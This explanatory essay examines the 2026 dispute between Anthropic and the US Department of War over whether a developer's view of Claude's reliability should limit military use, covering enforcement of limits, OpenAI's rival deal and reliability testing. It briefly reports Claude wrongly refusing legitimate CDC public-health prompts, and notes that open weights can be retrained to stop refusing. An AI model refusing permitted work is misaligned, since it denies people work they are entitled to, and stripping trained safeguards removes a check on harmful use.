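# Should an AI developer's judgement of its models' reliability set the limits on military use?

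## The dispute and what is being decided

Armed forces now buy general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models from the private companies that train them, and some of those companies attach conditions to the sale. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, will not supply its models to run fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, because it believes the models are not reliable enough. The US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) says this is not a supplier's decision. In February 2026 the disagreement led President Donald Trump to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

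The dispute is about both how reliable the model is and who has the authority to decide whether to use it. Even if the model is as unreliable as its developer believes, the government may still be entitled to make that decision, though it may lack the knowledge to make it well. Any defence ministry that buys a model it did not train will have to decide how much weight to give the developer's opinion of it.

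### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most advanced AI models of its day. Claude is a large language model that Anthropic trained on very large datasets to pick up patterns in language. It answers written requests and, when connected to other software, can carry out tasks without a person directing each step. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, which heard part of the dispute, described a possible military use of this ability in which Claude would classify an object as a military target, determine that it met the criteria for an attack, and launch the strike.

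US policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by what the human operator does. The Congressional Research Service summarises the directive in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention by an operator. A human-supervised weapon does the same while an operator watches and can halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives "fire and forget" guided missiles as an example. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the department had put Claude, or any other frontier model, in such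 a weapon.

The known military uses of Claude are mostly decision support, in which a model informs a human who then decides. For example, a model might rank possible targets and an officer would choose among them. The line between decision support and an autonomous weapon is less firm than the definitions suggest. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, so a contract that forbids "fully autonomous weapons" relies on a term whose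 official meaning is under revision.

Reliability is the probability that a system does what is required across the situations it will meet in use, whereas capability is what it can do at its best. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical engineering to divide reliability into four parts, all independent of raw capability: consistency (whether the system behaves the same way on repeated runs), robustness (whether it degrades gradually or fails abruptly when conditions change), predictability (whether it can detect when it is likely to fail) and safety (how severe its failures are). For example, a model that identifies vehicles in clear drone footage better than most human analysts should still not be allowed to fire if it mistakes ambulances for troop carriers when there is smoke.

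### From first use to the ban

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) dates the company's support for the US military from June 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* reports that Anthropic reached classified networks early through its partners Amazon, whose cloud already held classified material, and Palantir, a defence contractor. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security customers.

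These models came with a usage policy, the contractual list of uses a developer forbids. By January 2026 the department's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department knew of these restrictions and did not treat them as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

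In July 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million, to prototype frontier AI for national security. Google, OpenAI and xAI received awards with the same ceiling, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. But until early 2026 Anthropic's was the only AI system that could operate in the department's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

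The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give all the department's personnel access to AI models. The department asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

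Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the department, later gave his side of them on a podcast, according to *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, an Associated Press report in SecurityWeek. He presented the company with scenarios, including a drone swarm and a Chinese hypersonic missile that left 90 seconds to respond, and Anthropic offered an exception for each. Michael decided that exceptions would not be enough because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years.

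The department and Anthropic disagree about how such exceptions would have worked. Michael declared in court that Anthropic's leaders had told him on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An unnamed defence official gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a similar account about an intercontinental missile, in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in effect that the military could call and the company would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had already agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence. The difference matters because an exception written in advance is an ordinary contract term, but having to call for one during an attack would put the supplier in the chain of command.

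On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the department's bargaining position its policy for all suppliers. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), directed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. It also required models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The rest of the memorandum is about speed. Hegseth wanted the latest models in service within 30 days of public release, and told his staff to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning that models do not behave entirely as people intend. He also told officials to eliminate "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, the military's procedures for checking that a system works. If the department takes the judgement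 of reliability away from developers, it has to make that judgement itself, using the procedures that the memorandum put under pressure.

Amodei wrote to Michael on 15 January that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" (recognisable ways in which a system goes wrong) and were not a criticism of how the department ran its operations. By then the department was growing suspicious of Anthropic. According to reports, the military had used Claude in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic had asked about the department's use of its model. Officials feared, according to the Congressional Research Service, that the company might try to limit uses it disliked. Michael later cited an Anthropic executive's question to a software vendor about one operation. Amodei had told the department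 before the ban that the company did not object to the use of its model in that operation.

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier from certain contracts on security grounds, or the department might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law, to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.

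Anthropic refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company could not "in good conscience accede", and pointed out that one threat treated the company as a security risk while the other treated Claude as essential to national security. He offered to help move the department to another provider. Talks over wording had not produced an agreement. On 27 February, Amodei told CBS News that one draft seemed to meet Anthropic's terms but then qualified them with phrases such as "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate" (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

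Trump announced the ban on social media at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. It included a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial activity with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI had its own deal with the department. The formal designation is dated 3 March and reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same morning Michael sent Amodei a draft of new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued on 9 March. A district court in California ruled the measures unlawful in August 2026, but in September the D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion under a different statute.

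### A dispute about who decides

On the day Anthropic refused, the department denied wanting either of the forbidden uses. Its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and did not want "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO says it 'cannot in good conscience accede' to Pentagon's demands*, 2026). Anthropic knew of no government mission that its two exceptions had affected. Amodei told CBS News that the company accepted 98 or 99 per cent of the uses the department wanted.

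Taken at face value, this means the limits did not hinder the department at the time, yet it was willing to lose a widely used supplier over them. The explanation is in Parnell's next point, that the department would not let any company dictate the terms on which it makes operational decisions. Hegseth made the same complaint on 27 February, when he accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

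I would not be safe, though, to read Parnell's denial as a promise.

Directive 3000.09 requires commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander meets that requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own. The department counts this as human involvement, while Amodei would call the weapon fully autonomous. The word "illegal" leaves a similar gap, because Amodei is worried about surveillance practices that current law permits. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*, noted at the time that the dispute might rest on how each side defined "autonomous" and "surveillance". Michael was franker a week after the ban, when he told the podcast that he needed a partner who would work with him on autonomy "because someday it'll be real". The department had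 no declared plan to cross Anthropic's lines, but it wanted to be free to do so later without asking.

Anthropic denied that it had sought a veto. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company's exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belonged to the military. This distinction has some merit, because a buyer who knows before signing that a product is unavailable for one class of task can plan around the gap. Michael would reply that nobody can list the tasks in advance, and that the military would have to go back to the supplier for each unforeseen one.

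### Three grounds for a limit

A developer can have three different reasons for forbidding a use. The model may be unable to do the task reliably. The law may forbid the use, or the use may violate rights that the law has yet to protect. Or the developer may object morally to taking part, however well the model works and whatever the law allows. Asking what would remove the limit helps tell these reasons apart. Better test results would answer an objection about reliability. A statute or a court ruling could answer a legal objection, but neither these nor better test results would necessarily resolve a moral one.

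Amodei's statement of 26 February gives different grounds for the two limits. He based his objection to surveillance on rights and gaps in the law. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale. The danger he described comes from a model that does this well, and he did not suggest in that passage that Claude would do it badly. Greater reliability would therefore strengthen this objection.

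His main argument on weapons was that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He said Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that put American troops and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the department had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve the systems. He told CBS News that an unreliable weapon could target the wrong person, shoot a civilian or fire on its own side.

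He also argued that these weapons raise a problem of oversight. Soldiers belong to a chain of accountability that assumes people will use common sense, and an army of ten million drones controlled by one person would lack that check. His concern is the distribution of power, so perfectly reliable drones would not resolve this concern and might make the problem worse, because they would carry out every order.

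Anthropic separated its technical and moral reasons less neatly in private correspondence than in its public statements. The emails in the record of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California include a technical worry about surveillance too, that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The company also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", a moral reason that applies to both limits. Hegseth treated the whole position as moral and dismissed it as "corporate virtue-signaling".

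If he were right about the weapons limit, evidence about the model would not matter, since no test result would change Anthropic's mind. The offer of joint research counts against that reading, as does Amodei's remark to CBS that the company was "not categorically against" such weapons. But Amodei named no error rate or test that would satisfy him, in the statement or in the interview, so the department could not know what it would take to lift the limit. A related weakness is that the limit bans the whole category, even though the risk may differ between tasks. Michael argued, for example, that an autonomous shot at a missile in space carries little risk because there is nothing else there to hit. If so, a model might be reliable enough for that task even if it were hopeless in a crowded city.

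Amodei based his claim to authority on Anthropic being "a good judge of what our models can do reliably". That claim is relevant to limits based on reliability but adds little to the case for constitutional or moral limits. A developer has no special knowledge of what the Constitution permits, and Amodei himself said that in the long run these questions were for Congress. A company also doesn't need technical expertise to decline a sale on moral grounds. Only limits based on how the model behaves may draw on knowledge that the developer has and the government lacks. The strength of the developer's case for those limits depends on how it acquired that knowledge.

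## How a judgement becomes a limit, and how a limit is removed

A developer that believes its model will fail at a task has to impose a deployment limit to stop people from using the model for that task. A deployment limit is any rule or technical measure that forbids or prevents a given use of a model. Developers have six main ways to impose one, and with some of them the developer cannot tell when a customer ignores the limit.

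| Means | Who can see a breach | Who can stop it | What happens when it misfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The customer, and the developer only if someone tells it | The customer; the developer can sue or end the contract afterwards | A harmless task stays forbidden until both sides change the wording |
| Training the model to refuse | The user, who sees the model decline | Nobody needs to act, because the model declines by itself | A legitimate request fails, and the lasting cure may be a new model |
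| Classifier (software that screens requests and answers) | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it, if it can block as well as record | It blocks legitimate work or misses forbidden work, but its operator can adjust it without retraining the model |
| Control of where the model runs | The host, as far as the contract lets it look | The host, by cutting access | A mistaken cut-off or an outage halts every task at once |
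| Developer's staff on site | The staff, for the work they are shown | The commander, unless the contract gives the staff a power to halt work | Staff hold up an operation they have misunderstood |
| Withholding or withdrawing the product | Both sides | The developer, before delivery or while it hosts the service | The customer loses the harmless uses too |

### Claude Gov after delivery

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs software that monitors requests and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. The policy rules out certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", so a judgement about reliability becomes part of the contract.

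Claude Gov had less protection. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that its usage policy, which contained the two disputed limits, was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy and could not see the prompts that the department's users typed. Software recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. If an officer had put Claude in charge of a weapon, the company would have had to learn of it from a partner, a leak or the press.

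Anthropic knew just as little about the uses it allowed. An American airstrike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

Anthropic also cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is deployed. The deployed model is static. Ordinary software receives updates, but changing Claude means training a new model to replace the old one completely. The cloud providers and the department test each new model before it goes into service, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with that of reference models and people.

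These facts removed the basis for the department's main fear. In the memorandum that justified the supply chain risk designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that the department had crossed the company's red lines. The government did not show how the company could do this. In court, it relied instead on a narrower worry, that Anthropic might hide changes in a future model.

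The same facts create a problem for Anthropic. If it discovered after delivery that Claude misreads a certain kind of radar image, it could warn the department and offer a better model, but the old one would keep running until the department chose to replace it. A contract written in 2025 reflects what the developer knew then, and later findings change the limit only if the customer agrees.

A European developer would depend just as heavily on its contract. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), so the company would have no regulator to turn to.

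### Refusals and classifiers

The D.C. Circuit described Anthropic's control differently, stressing that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains the model on a "constitution", a written set of principles such as weighing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy.

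Both courts can be right, because they were describing different layers. A trained refusal works wherever the model runs, even if the developer cannot see how it is used. But the California court found that Anthropic could not enforce the usage policy on Claude Gov by technical means. The court's order describes only one refusal incident, which occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 and involved the commercial model. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Nothing in the record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. A public health agency presumably has good reason to ask questions that would look dangerous coming from a stranger, so the refusals were probably ordinary mistakes.

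A mistaken refusal would do more harm in combat. A senior official told Axios that it was unworkable to have Claude "unexpectedly block certain applications" (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026). This is a fair complaint about enforcing a limit through refusals. With a contract, the customer at least knows in advance what it may not do, whereas a user may discover a trained refusal only when the model declines. And since a delivered model doesn't change, a unit that runs into a mistaken refusal may have to wait for a new model or switch to another one.

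Refusals also suit some limits much better than others. A model can recognise a request for a nerve agent recipe from its wording, but a request to say whether an image shows a tank looks the same whether the answer goes to an analyst or directly to a missile launcher. To refuse only when the answer goes to the launcher, the model would need information about what the surrounding system does with its answers, and whoever builds that system can leave this out of the prompt. Training a model to refuse is therefore a poor way to enforce a limit on fully autonomous weapons, though it may work for tasks that are dangerous however the customer uses the answer.

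Classifiers have part of the same weakness, but they can detect patterns across many requests. Ten thousand images an hour, with no pause for a human to read the answers, would strongly suggest that no human was reading them. This helps the developer only if it runs the classifier or at least sees the results, and Anthropic did neither on Claude Gov.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal with the Department of War hours after the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI's stated red lines are mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two match Anthropic's. But the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused.

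The weapons clause forbids the department to let the system direct autonomous weapons on its own where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This adds little to the department's existing rules, because the clause does not require human control where Directive 3000.09 does not. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. But in the language it published, only the sentence on testing gives the directive's date. The clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, and the department has since been ordered to revise that policy.

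OpenAI strengthened the surveillance clause within days. The amendment of 2 March 2026 bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sources, the legal gap Amodei had complained about. It covers only intentional surveillance, so it does not address Anthropic's technical worry that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

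OpenAI relies more on how the model is deployed than on the contract's wording. It supplies the model only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as drones). It runs what it calls a safety stack, including classifiers it can update, and says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, with safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI could terminate the contract if the department broke it.

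The company argues that a cloud-only service cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need a model on board, but I would be more cautious.

A drone with a working data link could take orders from a distant data centre, and a cloud model could pick targets for simpler software on the drone to attack. A drone needs its own software when jamming cuts that link. Cloud hosting makes the forbidden use harder and gives OpenAI a chance of noticing it, which Anthropic never had. Whether OpenAI would notice depends on what it is allowed to inspect. In an internal memorandum that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival on the night Anthropic lost the contract.

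Outsiders cannot settle the point from the contract papers. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages on the department's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The pages include OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February, but the government redacted the whole section titled "System Oversight". Another clause allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. The engineers would see a good deal there, but their stated job is to help the military use the system, and no published term lets them halt an operation.

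Two of the documents indicate that the department asked OpenAI to minimise how often its models refuse military requests. The department and OpenAI both said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. Even a draft request would show that officials saw refusals as a limit separate from the usage policy, and one to remove through negotiation.

By OpenAI's own account, the department accepted a supplier with more power to interrupt its work than Anthropic had. OpenAI runs filters on a live service and can update them. The department said it feared that Anthropic would switch Claude off or change it during an operation, but Anthropic could not do either. If technical control had been the main worry, OpenAI's terms should have troubled the department more than Anthropic's did. Its objection to Anthropic makes better sense as one about who writes the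 rules and whether it trusted the company.

### What Google and xAI accepted

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with several companies to put AI on its classified networks. The German broadcaster DW counted seven, including Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* added Oracle as an eighth. The agreements are for "lawful operational use". The Decoder presumed that the other companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI.

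Little more is public about Google's and xAI's terms. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers it received from either company. That is weak evidence that their terms include no oversight, because the government had not yet released their classified agreements. According to the Miami Herald, a Pentagon official told reporters that formal contracts with some of the companies were still to come when the department announced the agreements. Emirates 24/7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX* reports that one supplier, which it does not name, said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations.

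Hundreds of Google employees had urged the company that week to refuse all classified work, arguing that because it was secret, harmful uses might occur without their knowledge. Anthropic had the same visibility problem with Claude Gov. A better usage policy would not solve this problem, and withholding the product would solve it only by giving up all the harmless uses too.

Google and OpenAI both once had broader limits than Anthropic's. OpenAI's terms banned "military and warfare" uses until 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons and surveillance work in 2025. No government forced either change. A company can drop a limit it set for itself whenever it wants, which is one reason to be wary of relying on developers for limits that matter to the public.

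### Cutting off a service during a conflict

Two well-known cases show what a supplier can do when it still controls the service, though neither was about reliability. In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink satellite internet to Crimea, so that drone boats could attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol. Starlink would have worked well, but Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, refused because he feared that the company would be complicit in a major escalation of the war. His biographer Walter Isaacson first wrote that Musk had switched coverage off during the attack, then corrected this and said that coverage had never been on there.

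In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of an Israeli military intelligence unit's cloud and AI services after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The company's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. Microsoft hosted the service but learned of the breach from journalists, so OpenAI should be less confident that hosting lets a developer verify how a customer uses its model.

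The Starlink case is close to what Michael said he feared, a commander finding out in the middle of a war that a private company makes the final decision. But Musk could refuse only because SpaceX ran the network, whereas Anthropic had handed over its model and had no way to switch it off.

### How a government removes a limit

The easiest way to remove a limit is to change the contract. An "any lawful use" term removes the usage policy and leaves the law and the department's own rules as the only written limits. This hardly matters in unclassified work, where one source told Axios that people would use the models to make their PowerPoint slides faster, not to develop autonomous weapons (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). It matters on classified networks, where the military plans and runs operations. The term does not remove refusals that the developer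 has trained into the model. To remove those, the department has to ask for a different model, as the disputed OpenAI drafts suggest it considered doing.

If the developer will not sign, the government can stop buying from it. The department could have removed Claude under its ordinary procurement powers, and Amodei had offered to help. It chose exclusion instead, and on 5 March its chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and applied the ban to contractors as well.

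The exclusion was narrower than Hegseth had announced, and the government later conceded that no statute allowed his ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the Justice Department told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War. Under the designation, they could even use it as a tool to write software for a national security system. Morse (2026) reports in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the courts have split over whether the exclusion is legal, and that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case.

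The government still wanted Anthropic's models. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that, after Hegseth's ban, US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". News reports in the court record indicate that the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, around April. Excluding a supplier leaves its limit in place, and the government loses the uses that the supplier permitted. Other suppliers also see what a refusal may cost. Anthropic estimated that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

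Under the Defense Production Act, the government would instead have kept the product and removed the limit. The act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise orders for national defence. Hegseth threatened to use it but never did, so no court has decided whether it can make an AI developer supply a model on terms the developer rejects. How much the government would have to demand depends on the type of limit. The two limits on Claude Gov were contractual, so the government needed to change only the contract and not the model. To remove a trained refusal, it might have to compel engineers to train a new model, which is a much larger demand. Unwilling engineers might also do the work badly, and the government would have trouble detecting this.

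The department can avoid the negotiation by using models with downloadable weights. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own hardware, retrain it to stop refusing, and install it in a weapon with good enough hardware. The developer cannot see or stop any of this. Its licence may still forbid some uses, but that is again only a contract term. The startup Reflection, one of the companies that signed in May, makes such models. If the department used them, no developer would be watching for failures, so its own testers would have to do all the work of finding them.

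### When a rival supplies the same use

The department responded to Anthropic most effectively by buying from other companies. Anthropic's bargaining power had come mostly from being the only AI developer on the classified cloud. Tech Times reported in *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) that by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that at the end of August Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the platform where the dispute had begun.

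On 10 September Michael told reporters that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic. The work on Maven, Palantir's system for analysing military data, had moved months earlier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the leading model changes every month. This is a sound reason to have several suppliers, but having several also means that no single supplier's limit will constrain the department as much again.

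The department had planned to stop using Claude by the end of August but did so only around the start of October, because so many systems contained it, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. An official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the platform, which could not build agents or connect to an inbox, and did not say that its models were worse.

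Anthropic's limit kept Claude out of uses that Anthropic thought unsafe, at least on paper, even if the department could replace the company in about seven months. For a moral objection that may be enough, because the company has not taken part, whatever its rivals do. But an objection based on reliability is meant to protect soldiers and civilians, and they are safer only if the replacement model is more reliable or the delay gives someone time to test it. Michael's comparisons do not show whether the replacement is more reliable, because they cover speed and popularity with users rather than how often a model picks the wrong target.

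The refusal had some effect on the terms other companies obtained, though how much of this would have happened anyway is hard to know. OpenAI presented its red lines as an answer to Anthropic's, asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer, and tightened its surveillance clause within three days of announcing the deal. OpenAI says that several other leading developers generally share its red lines. If they all wrote an unconditional ban on fully autonomous weapons into their contracts, the department would have to wait, rely on models with downloadable weights, or train its own. But the first company to drop the ban would win the business, since the department has shown that it will pay to switch suppliers.

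## What must be known before a model can be called reliable enough

Anyone who decides whether to use a model for a military task has to estimate how often it will fail and judge whether that is acceptable. Both depend on what counts as a failure. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence. If a model looks for enemy vehicles in drone footage, missing a tank and marking an ambulance as a tank are both failures, but their consequences are very different. Pan and colleagues would count it as a success if the model detected that it lacked the evidence to decide and passed the image to a person.

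"Claude is reliable" and "Claude is unreliable" are therefore both incomplete claims. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes that no software system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim must state which respects and conditions it covers.

### The failure rate depends on the mix of situations

A model's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in different situations, weighted by how often each situation occurs:

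p = Σ w(s) × p(s)

Here s is a situation, w(s) is the share of cases in which it occurs, p(s) is the probability that the model fails in it, and Σ means adding up the results for every situation. The weights w(s) are the operational profile, which Musa (1993) described in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* as a quantitative account of how people will use a system. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) applies the same formula to image classifiers, with an integral in place of the sum.

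Suppose a model nearly always identifies targets correctly in routine conditions, but does worse under jamming and much worse against deception, such as decoys and camouflage. The tester has accurately measured the failure rate in each condition but has underestimated how often the enemy will use jamming and deception.

| Conditions | Model's failure rate | True share of cases | Assumed share of cases |
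|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.1% | 90% | 99% |
| Jammed | 2% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Deceptive | 30% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Overall failure rate | | 0.57% | 0.15% |

The true failure rate is 0.90 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.0057. The tester's estimate is about 0.0015, just over a quarter of that, even though every measurement of the model was correct. More than half of the failures come from the deceptive conditions, which make up one case in a hundred.

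The gap between the tester's estimate and the real chance of failure widens when the model makes many decisions. If failures are independent and each decision has probability p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 100 decisions, the tester would expect a 14% chance of at least one failure, but the real chance would be 44%.

A model's overall reliability is the average of its reliability in each kind of situation, weighted by how often that situation arises. Developers tend to know more about how reliable the model is in each situation, because they trained it and have seen it go wrong. Armed forces tend to know more about how often each situation will arise, because they know where they expect to fight and against whom. Neither can work out the overall reliability without the other's information. A benchmark score doesn't avoid the problem, because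 it is also a weighted average, and its weights come from whoever chose the questions.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

A model that has never failed in testing may still have a failure rate well above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the usual reference is a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it to estimate the highest plausible rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment is harmless.

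To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure in those trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the tester would then need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures, to support the original claim.

The choice of test cases also matters. If 30,000 trials followed the true mix in the table, only about 300 would involve deception. Even if the model passed all 300, the tester could say only that it fails in less than 1% of deceptive cases. It is more efficient to test the rare, difficult conditions far more often than they occur, then weight the results by how often each condition does occur.

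Some systems would need more tests than anyone could run. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for life-critical systems. A single copy would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before failing, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would be expected only after 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing would not make the testing feasible. Butler and Finelli projected how six real programs would improve as bugs were fixed, and estimated that finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would take at least 45,000 years for each program.

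Their result is less discouraging for systems that make few decisions. Software that receives ten inputs a second, such as a flight controller, has to be almost perfect on each one, but software that receives one a day can fail far more often per input and still meet the same mission target. A model that advises an officer a few times a day is closer to the second case than a model that steers a drone is. Running 30,000 prompts is also cheap, but it is hard to find 30,000 realistic battlefield cases for which somebody knows the right answer.

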